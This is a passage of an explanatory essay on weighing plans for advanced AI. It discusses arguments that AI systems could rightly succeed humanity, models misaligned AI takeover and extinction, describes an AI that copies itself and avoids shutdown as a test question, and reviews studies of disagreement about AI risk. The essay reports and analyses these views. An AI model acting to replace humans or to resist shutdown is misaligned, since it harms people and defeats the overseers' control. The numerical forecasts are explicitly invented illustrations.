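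She has reasons to distrust both. Drexel warns that Chinese "smart city" projects are bringing surveillance systems to poorer countries. The American chip rules of November 2026 require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempt companies with headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries by July, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships may give those countries more access to AI but also make them more dependent on China. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that other countries could join. But the dialogue announced in September 2026 includes only the two superpowers, and Trump described the joint guardrails as a matter for "the two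 of us".

An Indonesian who is as partial to her country as an American is to his might therefore prefer diffusion, under which her compatriots could run and adapt their own AI systems. If the diffusion plan were the only one to offer this, and she thought this made the future about 9% better, she would move that plan above the halt plan in her ranking. She might also want AI sooner than an American would, since poorer people have more to gain from growth.

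## Whether AI may replace humanity

Arguments about which country should lead in AI usually assume that people will still run the winning country. The starting values go further and give any future without humans a score of 0. Some people who build AI or write about it consider this preference for humans a prejudice. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", an unjustified bias towards one's own species.

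AI succession means AI systems replacing humanity as the main inhabitants or rulers of the future. People who see value in such a future have less reason to fear human extinction, so they may choose a different plan for the transition to advanced AI.

### Four meanings of succession

People use the word for at least four outcomes:

- Human extinction. Everyone dies, or people stop having children and the last generation grows old. This is succession only if AI systems carry on afterwards, and an AI that killed everyone might later break down.
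- Loss of control with humans alive. People survive, perhaps comfortably, while AI systems make the decisions that shape the world, much as humans now decide what happens to chimpanzees.
- Gradual merging. People add AI to their own brains and bodies until nobody can separate the two.
- A chosen handover. People give AI systems control, or let them inherit the world, when they could have refused.

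Even a handover to AI that people choose could leave them ruled by it, merged with it or extinct, and someone might welcome one of these outcomes and dread the others. The shared forecast covers extinction directly. If AI systems ruled over living people, the outcome would resemble either lasting despotism or the benevolent ruler whom nobody can remove, depending on how the systems behaved.

Merging humans with AI appeals to people who would rather not choose between them, but it may not be possible for long. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that people have not merged with swords, cars or laptops, although surgeons could implant some tools if anyone wanted them. Merging with AI would mean rewiring the brain so thoroughly that it might no longer be the same person's brain. He also expects the combination to become worse than AI alone,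 as happened in chess, where teams of humans and computers had an advantage over computers alone for only about ten years.

### The people who welcome a successor

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023 and has defended the idea since. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why AI or AI-enhanced humans will, in his view, inevitably take over. He argued that no government or organization can impose a single view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

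A halt plan conflicts with the claim about governments, since a few powerful ones might stop everyone else for a while. It can still be compatible with the conclusion, because an inevitable succession could happen in twenty years instead of three. Sutton also accepts that some kinds of succession would be bad, so even if he is right, people would still have to decide when it should happen and what should succeed them.

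Sutton thinks people should welcome being succeeded by AI. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, he told Patel, but people are now designing minds that can design other minds. He ranks this among the four great stages of the universe. He thinks people can choose whether to regard AI systems as part of humanity. They could say "they are our offspring and we should be proud of them", or they could be horrified. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urges his audience to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". His politics are closest to the diffusion plan. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit.

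Daniel Faggella, founder of the research firm Emerj, treats the succession of humanity by AI as a goal. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* introduces his idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and so valuable in itself that people would gladly let it determine the future. He has described the beings he hopes for as "the kind that is above man as man is above rodents". In *If they're conscious, we should step aside*, an episode of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, the astrophysicist Martin Rees argued that losing our species would be less of a tragedy than missing the chance to seed a far more diverse future.

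A person can want AI to succeed humanity without wanting a race to build it. Faggella sorts positions on AI in a grid, discussed on the London Futurists podcast, with the future people want on one axis and the methods they would use to get there on the other. Two people could both hope for a worthy successor while one wanted a global agreement to build it carefully and the other wanted no rules at all.

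In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit explains why such ideas might spread whether or not they are true. Most people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, which is uncomfortable because nearly everyone wants to think well of themselves. Believing that the replacement of humanity would be good, or is bound to happen, removes that discomfort. His explanation is plausible, but a comforting belief can be true, and he says he is not trying to refute the idea in that part of his essay. Supporters of succession can likewise argue that humans have an obvious motive for believing that humans should inherit the universe.

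### Minds made of something else

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes the most careful case for succession in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that once people can create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives, they should let humanity die out and give its resources to those beings. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation would have fewer children, or raise artificial children in place of biological ones, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company.

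His case depends on three premises: that minds matter whatever they are made of, that successors could live better lives than people, and that being human gives nobody a special claim on the future.

The usual argument for the first claim is that if interactions between neurons control everything a person does, and engineers can build parts that do the same job, they should eventually be able to build something that behaves as a person does. Shiller admits that such a machine might still feel nothing. But we conclude that other animals have experiences because they behave somewhat as we do and their brains work in similar ways, and he thinks the same reasoning would apply to sufficiently similar machines.

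The main objection is that nobody can tell whether a given AI system feels anything. People normally rely on what others say about themselves, but this evidence is especially weak for a chatbot trained on text in which humans describe their feelings. Commercial pressure makes it weaker. Kulveit notes that chatbot characters that claim to be conscious are better at winning attention and resources from users, while AI companies often instruct their products to deny being conscious. Either answer could come from training or instruction, without being evidence of whether the system feels anything.

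A mistake about whether machines are conscious could do enormous harm. Humans might mistreat vast numbers of machines that suffer, or give way to machines that fill the galaxy with activity no one experiences. Shiller calls doubt about machine consciousness very reasonable, but he adds that it offers little security to anyone who hates his conclusion, because a better theory of consciousness might remove that doubt. A person who would accept replacement by conscious machines but not by unconscious ones agrees with him about values and is unsure only whether machines can be conscious.

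### Better lives, and accidents

Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, not to be happy. People age, fall ill, want things they cannot have, and are often cruel. Shiller assumes that designers could leave these faults out and make beings who are wise, caring and permanently healthy. He also expects them to use fewer resources, since humans need food and have turned much of the Earth's surface into farmland to grow it.

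One objection is that hardship gives life depth. He replies that the designers could include whatever amount of hardship makes a life best, and that evolution is unlikely to have reached that amount by luck. Another is that we should improve humans instead. He answers that repairing a body and mind nobody designed is probably harder than starting afresh. He takes the loss of diversity more seriously, but thinks artificial beings could vary more than people do, and that a small number of humans could remain. These replies are reasonable if the designers have as much control as he assumes.

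Shiller's successors are carefully chosen, but an extinction caused by misaligned AI would involve no such choice. Developers train current systems and then find out what they are like, and a system that killed everyone would by definition not be what they intended. The race plan's 15% risk is therefore a risk of replacement by whatever systems happened to be running when things went wrong. Kulveit complains that people slide from claiming that some form of succession might one day be desirable to claiming that the forms likely to happen now are good.

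Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on how good an accidental successor to humanity would be. Christiano thinks people are misled by comparing AI systems to their children, and that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. Optimists picture AI descendants spreading through space and making their own strange kind of art, but he finds it equally realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximizing something like profit. He also separates two questions that people tend to confuse when they sympathize with AIs. An AI might have experiences that matter, so that people ought not to mistreat it, and still want things that would make the future worthless.

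Even so, Christiano does not think every unaligned AI would be a bad successor. Suppose engineers simulated a planet like Earth until a civilization evolved, then gave that civilization control of the real world. Its members would not share our goals, but they would have come from the same sort of process that produced us, and he sees no strong reason to expect them to be worse than us. He finds it plausible that decent beings would rather hand control to such a civilization than take a serious risk of extinction. He guessed that building an unaligned AI would secure about 25% of the value that an aligned one would, and said that more thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90%.

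Barnett is more favourable to unaligned AI. He suspects that many people dismiss its value because they imagine a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. A system trained on human culture might be less alien than that. He sees arguments on both sides about whether aligned AI would create more conscious experience than unaligned AI, and concludes that alignment work may be roughly neutral for a utilitarian who cares only about total welfare. Alignment work is much more clearly good for people alive now and for anyone who values the human species, since an AI that shares human preferences would presumably keep humans alive.

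### Whether humans have a special claim

Sutton told Patel that people should avoid a feeling of "entitlement", the idea that the future should go their way because they were here first. Shiller compares attachment to humanity with bias in favour of one's own race or sex. Racism is wrong partly because race doesn't affect how much someone can suffer or enjoy life. If AI systems could suffer and enjoy life as people do, what they are made of would seem morally irrelevant too.

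But people can give a being's interests equal weight without letting it replace them. A family can think its neighbours matter as much as itself and still refuse to give up its house to a larger, happier family. The analogy with racism supports treating AI systems fairly, and perhaps sharing resources with them, but it does not show that humans should disappear.

Some people think loyalty to humanity is legitimate in its own right. *Why I am not a successionist* prefers a future in which our actual descendants spread over the planets, even if they did so more slowly and achieved less total welfare. The essay asks readers to imagine that chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and that the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. This would differ from chimpanzees evolving into humans, because the llamas would not be the chimpanzees'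 descendants. David Miller's defence of partiality towards compatriots could be extended to humanity, but he requires that the relationship not rest on injustice, so loyalty that depended on keeping conscious machines as slaves would fail his test.

The appeal to descendants also has a weakness, because people living a million years from now may have values as strange to us as an AI's. Patel made a similar point to Sutton, saying that the Nazis were human too and that nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. If kinship were all that mattered, their victory would be no worse than anyone else's. Most people also care about what their successors are like. For this reason Patel wants AI systems to have good values, much as parents teach their children honesty without planning their careers. Sutton asked in reply whether there are any universal values to teach.

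Artificial offspring might also enrich human lives without replacing humans. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that people's lives have more meaning if human-like lives continue after their deaths, and that creating artificial beings could help ensure this. Because his argument rests on how these successors would benefit humans, it gives humans no reason to die out sooner.

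### Killing, taking and agreeing

Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), part of his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", distinguishes an AI's goals from how it treats people. Clippy, a nickname for the paperclip maximizer, has goals that seem worthless to us, but it also kills everyone and takes what belongs to them. An AI with better goals would still be wrong to do this, and Carlsmith observes that a simple utilitarian one could, since human bodies contain atoms that might produce more pleasure in some other arrangement.

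Carlsmith opposes an accidental AI takeover but is not hostile to AI systems. He thinks the shortest good argument for worrying about AI is that it would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. But he warns that people who distrust every mind unlike their own may try to control the whole future themselves, which is what they feared the AI would do. He wants humanity to be a species that aliens would have no reason to fear.

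Supporters of succession mostly agree with him about killing. Shiller says his thesis does not justify forcing a replacement on living people, and Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary. So neither of them defends an extinction caused by an AI race, and the consent argument applies to it in full.

Shiller also says that nobody should be barred from having natural children, which would make voluntary extinction hard to achieve. If a million people carried on and each couple had three children who grew up to do the same, there would be about eight billion people again after 22 generations. Humanity would die out only if nearly everyone agreed to stop and their children never changed their minds. Kulveit doubts that people would agree to this, since most want their children to inherit the future, and he expects that the main routes to replacement would be "force or trickery". He denies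 that people alive today have the right to decide on extinction for everyone who might come after them. But he allows that a wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover, after developing its own abilities much further.

### What a future of AIs alone would have to be worth

To see what this disagreement does to the choice of plan, let s be the worth of a future in which AI systems outlive humanity, where a future with humans is worth 1. Suppose also that each year before launch costs 0.1% of the future's worth, whoever lives in it. The halt plan then keeps 98% of that worth, the diffusion plan 99% and the race plan 99.7%, so the scores are:

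- Halt plan: 0.98 × (0.98 + 0.02s)
- Race plan: 0.997 × (0.85 + 0.15s)
- Diffusion plan: 0.99 × (0.90 + 0.10s)

| Worth of a future of AIs alone (s) | Halt plan | Race plan | Diffusion plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 0.847 | 0.891 |
| 0.25 | 0.965 | 0.885 | 0.916 |
| 0.5 | 0.970 | 0.922 | 0.941 |
| 0.87 | 0.977 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.997 | 0.990 |

The race plan beats the halt plan when s is above about 0.87. The diffusion plan never comes first, although it is very close to the other two at that point. With Christiano's guess of 25%, the halt plan is well ahead. He calls an AI a good successor if handing over to it would be better than a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction, which puts the threshold at roughly 0.9. On these numbers, anyone who expected an accident to produce an AI that good should favour the race plan.

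The break-even depends on how much value each year of delay loses. At 0.5% a year it falls to 0.34, and at 0.01% a year it rises to 0.99. If delay loses nothing, the break-even is exactly 1. Someone who values the two futures equally would then score all three plans at 1 and have no reason to prefer any of them, even though one carries a 15% risk of killing everybody and another 2%.

If AI systems would fill the coming centuries as well as later human generations would, an impersonal planner loses most of her reason to fear extinction, even though she cares greatly about the far future. Her remaining reason is the death of eight billion people. Bostrom's estimate for the Virgo Supercluster allows for about 10²³ people alive at once, so eight billion is less than one part in ten trillion of the total. The same reasoning that made a ten-million-year delay worthwhile to reduce extinction risk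 now makes that risk almost irrelevant. For someone who counts only people alive today, s makes little difference.

Many people will think this shows that the impersonal view leaves something out. A planner could think an AI future just as good as a human one and still think it gravely wrong to kill everyone to get there. If she counted the killing as a loss of 13% of the future's value, s would in effect drop from 1 to 0.87, and she would be indifferent between the halt plan and the race plan. If she counted it as a larger loss, she would prefer the halt plan.

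### A value and an open question in one number

Suppose an AI future is worth v if the systems have experiences and nothing if they don't. If p is the probability that they do, then s = p × v, so people can disagree about s because they disagree about p or about v. One planner thinks conscious machines would matter as much as people (v = 1) but gives them only a 50% chance of being conscious. Another is certain they would be conscious but cares half as much about them as about humans (v = 0.5). Both have an s of 0.5 and favour the halt plan. If the machines were proved conscious, the first planner's s would rise to 1 and she would switch to the race plan, while the second planner's s would stay at 0.5.

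So the first planner's disagreement with a supporter of succession depends on an empirical question, while the second planner's depends on values. But nobody knows what evidence would settle empirical questions about consciousness. Some philosophers also doubt that experience is what gives a life its worth, which is a dispute about values.

The formula seems to favor the AI future even at small probabilities if v is large. For someone who thought the successors' lives could be a hundred times as good as ours, a chance of less than 1% that they are conscious would be enough to reach an s of 0.87. But this compares the AI future with a human future in which people never create such beings. As Christiano points out, both sides of the debate might want the universe to contain many flourishing AI systems eventually, and humans who survive keep the option of creating them.

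Suppose a planner agrees with Shiller and thinks a well-designed AI civilization would be worth 2, compared with 1 for a human one. She gives a surviving humanity an even chance of creating it deliberately, so a future in which humans survive is worth 1.5 on average. She thinks an accidental successor has an even chance of being as good as the designed one and would otherwise be worth nothing, so the future after an accident is worth 1 on average. Her s is 1 divided by 1.5, or 0.67, and she ranks the halt plan first. Barnett might answer that few people are motivated by utilitarian aims, so humans would be unlikely to create such a civilization on purpose. If she lowered the chance of deliberate creation to one in ten, s would rise to 0.91 and she would favour the race plan.

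## How much of the gap values explain when beliefs are held fixed

Real opponents seldom differ on just one value. A supporter of a halt and a supporter of a race may disagree about both the odds of extinction and the importance of future generations, and their choice of plan isn't enough to tell which disagreement separates them. Researchers have looked for the source of these disagreements by analyzing recorded arguments, having forecasters with opposing views work together, and comparing manifestos.

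### What podcast guests disagree about

Lex Fridman hosts a podcast of long interviews with scientists, company heads and writers, often about AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026, revised in September) analysed nearly all of the 493 episodes he released up to March 2026. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks, then broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. Another model compared the two results and produced a final version. The models sorted premises into present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements. They also supplied any premises that a guest's argument needed but the guest had left unsaid.

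This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. Koçak and colleagues then picked three debates: existential risk (209 conclusions), jobs (120) and human relationships (98). In each, they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and used the models to judge whether one person could consistently hold both. By that test, 7,526 of 9,182 pairs conflicted on existential risk, 869 of 2,358 on jobs and 265 of 1,030 on relationships.

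For each conflicting pair, the models looked for clashing premises. They classified a clash as a root if settling the other clashes would not resolve it. The table shows the average make-up of the roots in each debate.

| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
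| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk are about forecasts or causes. For example, the models found seven clashes between Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. Three of the clashes were root disagreements, about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second try.

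Values explain a larger share of the gap in the debate about relationships, though this could partly be chance because only 65 conclusions in that debate take a side. Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes an AI companion, told Fridman that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute her measurements but thinks contact with real people is preferable, and no further measurement would settle that disagreement.

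### What the percentages leave out

The estimate that values explain 11% of the disagreement over existential risk depends on several choices. If we count every clash and not just the roots, the share rises to 16%. In a few cases that the models labelled oddly, Koçak and colleagues also counted a dispute about evidence as a dispute about values, such as whether anyone can validly put a probability on an AI catastrophe. That is a broader idea of value than a disagreement about what matters. Two doctoral students checked a sample of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, but they did not check how the models sorted clashes into types.

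Speakers also leave values unsaid. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises, compared with about 9% of the factual ones. Koçak and colleagues reply that because the models did infer these values, they could still appear as disagreements, as they did in the debate about relationships. This answers only part of the worry, because a model can only supply the value an argument needs, and two people can share that value but differ in how strongly they hold it. When LeCun and Yampolskiy both call extinction unacceptable, one might refuse a 1% risk and the other even a one-in-a-million risk.

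The most important limit is that guests were answering how dangerous AI is, which depends almost entirely on facts, so their disagreements will mostly be factual. A dispute over what to do would involve more values. The podcast guests reached 157 conclusions about regulation, 138 about the concentration of power and 31 about competition between countries, the topics where liberty and loyalty would matter most, but Koçak and colleagues did not pair these conclusions. They also paired only optimists with pessimists, so they would never compare two guests who were equally worried about AI but wanted opposite plans.

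Values do matter in one part of the existential-risk debate. Koçak and colleagues grouped the debate's arguments under five underlying questions, one of which is whether advanced AI will be humanity's protector or its successor. They describe the disagreement over this question as partly about what will happen and partly about what would be good. Some guests are glad that machines could carry life from Earth to other planets even if biological humans died. Others reply that nothing of value would be left if every conscious mind disappeared.

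### Eight weeks of argument

Three years earlier, in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

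For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

From start to end, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Little of even this small change was due to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

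Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

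Some failure to converge is normal. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scientists who had worked with their opponents, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and the rest said it was complicated.

The two groups agreed more than you would expect from their headline numbers. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a severe outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the sceptics gave 30%. They disagreed far more about timing. The median date by which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

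Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the gap to worldviews that go beyond AI. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants reasoned from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct, as humans did with many large mammals, and they gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar division among 111 AI experts, who tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't. These are still beliefs about how the world works and how to learn about it, but they are so general that no single event is likely to overturn them.

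Koçak and colleagues cite the project as support for their own finding, since opponents who talked for weeks had ample chance to bring up unspoken values. This support is weaker than it seems because participants had to agree on a probability, and a person's views about liberty or future generations should not affect that estimate.

One sceptic saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die than to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". This remark shows more clearly than the medians do that the choice of policy can be separate from the odds, since the difference between 1% and 25% doesn't matter to someone whose limit on acceptable risk is that low.

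### Three manifestos

Manifestos, unlike forecasts, are mostly about what their writers want. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares one text from each of three camps: MIRI's statement of the danger from superintelligence, Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on the harm AI does to marginalised people today. It examines what each text treats as a good future, whose interests and which values it puts first, what role it gives science, and how much control it attributes to people.

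Oldenburg and Papyshev found three different ideas of a good future. MIRI puts survival first and leaves other goods until people are safe. Andreessen wants growth and abundance, which he thinks markets and entrepreneurs create and regulators obstruct. DAIR wants technology that serves the needs of communities, with a right to refuse harmful systems even when engineers could build them. The three also disagree about who should decide. MIRI relies on governments acting together, Andreessen on people who build things, and DAIR on the people technology affects. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that these differences go beyond policy and are "deeply conflicting visions of society itself".

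The podcast study finds mostly beliefs and the manifesto study finds values throughout, probably because manifestos are written to declare values, while interviewers keep asking guests for reasons. Oldenburg and Papyshev also read only one text per camp, and they call the result a snapshot.

Their comparison also can't separate values from beliefs, because a text's priorities depend on what its writers think is happening. Anyone convinced that superintelligence will soon kill everybody would write about survival, whatever kind of society they preferred. Andreessen might put survival first too if he shared MIRI's forecast, and some people at MIRI might want fast growth if they shared his. To separate the two effects, we would have to vary the values while keeping the forecast fixed, then vary the forecast while keeping the values fixed.

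### Two more forecasts

None of these three studies does that, but the invented forecast for the three plans makes it possible. The table adds a pessimistic forecast and a sceptical one, both with the same launch dates, chances of despotism and chances that one's own country leads as the original.

| Extinction risk | Halt plan | Race plan | Diffusion plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic forecast | 20% | 95% | 90% |
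| Shared forecast | 2% | 15% | 10% |
| Sceptical forecast | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

These numbers are also invented, but some people hold similar views. The pessimistic row is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view, and the median sceptic in the forecasting project gave 0.12%. The next table shows which plan ranks first for each set of values under each forecast.

| Values | Pessimistic forecast | Shared forecast | Sceptical forecast |
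|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| Cautious about risk (gamma 2), lifespans unchanged | Halt | Halt | Race |
| Less cautious (gamma 1), AI halves the death rate | Halt | Race | Race |
| Only people alive now count, and 1 in 40 dies each year | Halt | Race | Race |
| Lasting despotism is as bad as extinction | Halt | Diffusion | Diffusion |
| A rival's lead is worth half as much as one's own | Halt | Race | Race |
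| AI successors are worth as much as humans, and each year's delay costs 0.1% | Race | Race | Race |

Under the pessimistic forecast, values hardly matter. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the halt plan and a 10% chance of surviving the diffusion plan, its nearest competitor. The halt plan would lose to diffusion only if the futures it led to were worth less than an eighth as much, and no concern about liberty, delay or national leadership in the table lowers their worth by nearly that much. Accepting AI successors is the exception because it removes most of the loss from extinction. Even then, a future of AIs alone would have to be worth about 98% as much as a human one to change the ranking, compared with 87% under the shared forecast.

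The halt plan is the best plan in most of that column, but it is still not very attractive. With gamma at 2 and lifespans unchanged, it scores 88, compared with 100 for never building superintelligence. Someone with those values who believed the pessimistic forecast would therefore want a ban with no end date.

The sceptical forecast has nearly the opposite effect. On the starting values, the halt plan leads by only 0.1 percentage points, so almost any other concern puts another plan ahead. The diffusion plan overtakes it if a future under lasting despotism is worth even 1.2% less than a free one, and the race plan overtakes it if a rival's lead is worth 1% less than one's own. A loss from delay of just over 0.01% a year is also enough to remove its lead. Values still matter under this forecast, but for most of them the choice is between racing and diffusion.

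In the middle case, under the shared forecast, each value can change which plan comes first. If the halt plan's extinction risk stays at 2%, that plan comes first in every row except the last once the race plan's risk is above about 36% and the diffusion plan's is above about 24%. Anyone who believes the risks are that high can support a halt without deciding how much future generations or fellow citizens count.

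The sceptical column is probably too favourable to the race plan in the two economic rows, since people who think AI is almost harmless often have reason to doubt Jones's 10% growth too. If AI raised growth only from 2% to 3%, the cautious planner would still rank the race plan first, but the plan's lead over diffusion would shrink from about 1 point to 0.2.

Two kinds of value don't fit into the table: limits on risk and absolute prohibitions. All three plans exceed a 1% risk limit under the shared and pessimistic forecasts. All three meet it under the sceptical forecast, so the choice between them there depends on other values. A rule against ever banning research is an example of an absolute prohibition, and it excludes the halt plan in every column.

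### Why there is no single percentage

Suppose a pessimist who holds the impersonal view favours a halt, and a sceptic who counts only people alive now favours a race. To show how much of their disagreement comes from values, the table scores the plans for them and for the two people who combine one's beliefs with the other's values. Diffusion is not the top-scoring plan for any of the four.

| | Impersonal view | Only people alive now count |
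|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic forecast | Halt (0.80, against 0.05 for race) | Halt (0.49, against 0.05 for race) |
| Sceptical forecast | Halt (0.999, against 0.997 for race) | Race (0.92, against 0.61 for halt) |

If the pessimist adopted only the sceptic's beliefs, she would still favour a halt, though barely. She would also favour a halt if she adopted only his values. She switches to the race plan only if she adopts both. Whichever she changes second seems to explain the whole switch, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of it is due to values.

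We could instead measure how far the scores move, but the shares due to beliefs and values then depend on whose forecast we compare with the sceptic's. The halt plan is 0.75 ahead of the race plan for the pessimist and 0.32 behind it for the sceptic. About 70% of that change comes from beliefs and 30% from values, whichever we change first. If we compare the sceptic with someone who holds the impersonal view and accepts the shared forecast, the halt plan's lead goes from 0.13 to −0.32, and about 28% of the change comes from beliefs and 72% from values. Both comparisons use the same sceptic and the same two sets of values.

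A percentage describes a particular pair or group of people, not the debate as a whole. The 11% from Fridman's podcast depends partly on whom he invited. If his guests had all shared the same values, the figure would have been zero, even if other people's values differed.

For an actual pair of people, it is more useful to ask which changes would alter the plan each person favours. Either new beliefs or new values would move the sceptic to the halt plan, but the pessimist would move to the race plan only if both her beliefs and her values changed. Persuading her may be easier than this suggests, because once she accepts the sceptical forecast, the halt plan's lead is so small that the slightest downside to delay would remove it.

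### When values shape beliefs

These comparisons assume that a person's values could change without changing her forecast. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge a long line of research suggesting that people often interpret evidence about danger through their worldviews and moral commitments. But they study only where people's arguments diverge, not why people hold the beliefs behind them. If a guest sincerely rested his case on a forecast that he found convincing because it suited his values, the podcast study would count the disagreement as one about forecasts.

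One of their results fits this worry, since guests from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. People who profit from AI may find good news about it easier to believe. But they may also know things that academics don't, and people who expected a disaster may have stayed out of the industry, so the pattern doesn't show that interests distort beliefs.

Rosenberg and colleagues are also unsure how much people's estimates come from explicit arguments. They suggest worldviews that are hard to put into words may play a part, as may motivated reasoning, where people reach the conclusion they want. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely treat such a change as a sign that someone they trusted had learned something new than follow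 it out of conformity.

A small distortion in a forecast can change which plan a person favours. Suppose a person thinks a future under despotism is worth half as much as a free one. She favours the halt plan if she puts its chance of despotism at 12%, but diffusion if she puts it at 20%. Someone with the starting values, who counts despotism as no loss, would favour the halt plan at either figure. Now suppose her hatred of tyranny led her to read mixed evidence as 20%. A study that took her forecast as given would attribute part of her choice to a belief about governments, even though all of it came from that value.

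Beliefs can also shape values. Kulveit argues that people who become convinced that AI will replace humanity anyway have a motive to decide that this would be good. Someone who expects extinction within a few years may come to care less about freedom. And some people may pick a plan first, perhaps because their friends support it, and then adopt the forecasts and values that go with it.

We could look for this influence in beliefs that have little logical connection, such as whether AI is likely to kill everyone and whether a treaty's inspectors would abuse their power. If people who prize liberty usually think that AI is safe and inspectors are dangerous, while people who fear extinction usually believe the reverse, something other than the evidence is probably linking the two beliefs. It may not be a value, since a general distrust of experts could produce the same pattern. None of the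 three studies ran this test.

If values influence forecasts, evidence will settle less of the disagreement than the podcast study implies, but it can still settle some. The sceptics in the forecasting project were usually unmoved by theory, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates. Koçak and colleagues worry that this openness to evidence may not last, because disagreements that now rest mainly on forecasts and claims about causes could become conflicts of identity and value as a subject becomes politicised.

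## Choosing a plan when unsure which values are right

The pessimist and the sceptic each knew what they valued, but many people are less sure. Someone might think that future generations probably count as much as people alive now, but be unsure, and still have to decide whether to support a halt. Being unsure which moral view is right, as distinct from being unsure about facts, is called moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members know exactly what the tax would cost people now and how much it would help people later, but they don't know how to weigh one against the other.

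Most methods for such cases start from credences, which are a person's degrees of confidence in different views, from 0 to 100%. Suppose a planner accepts the shared forecast and has credences, also invented, of 45% in the impersonal view and 35% in the person-affecting view. The other 20% goes to a view that agrees with the impersonal one except that it counts lasting despotism as no better than extinction. The table scores the plans on each view, using Bostrom's death rate of 1 in 40 a year for people waiting for a launch.

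| View | Credence | Halt plan | Race plan | Diffusion plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | 45% | 0.980 | 0.850 | 0.900 |
| Person-affecting | 35% | 0.594 | 0.789 | 0.701 |
| Despotism as bad as extinction | 20% | 0.862 | 0.765 | 0.873 |

Each plan comes first on one view, so the planner needs a way to combine them.

### Following the likeliest view

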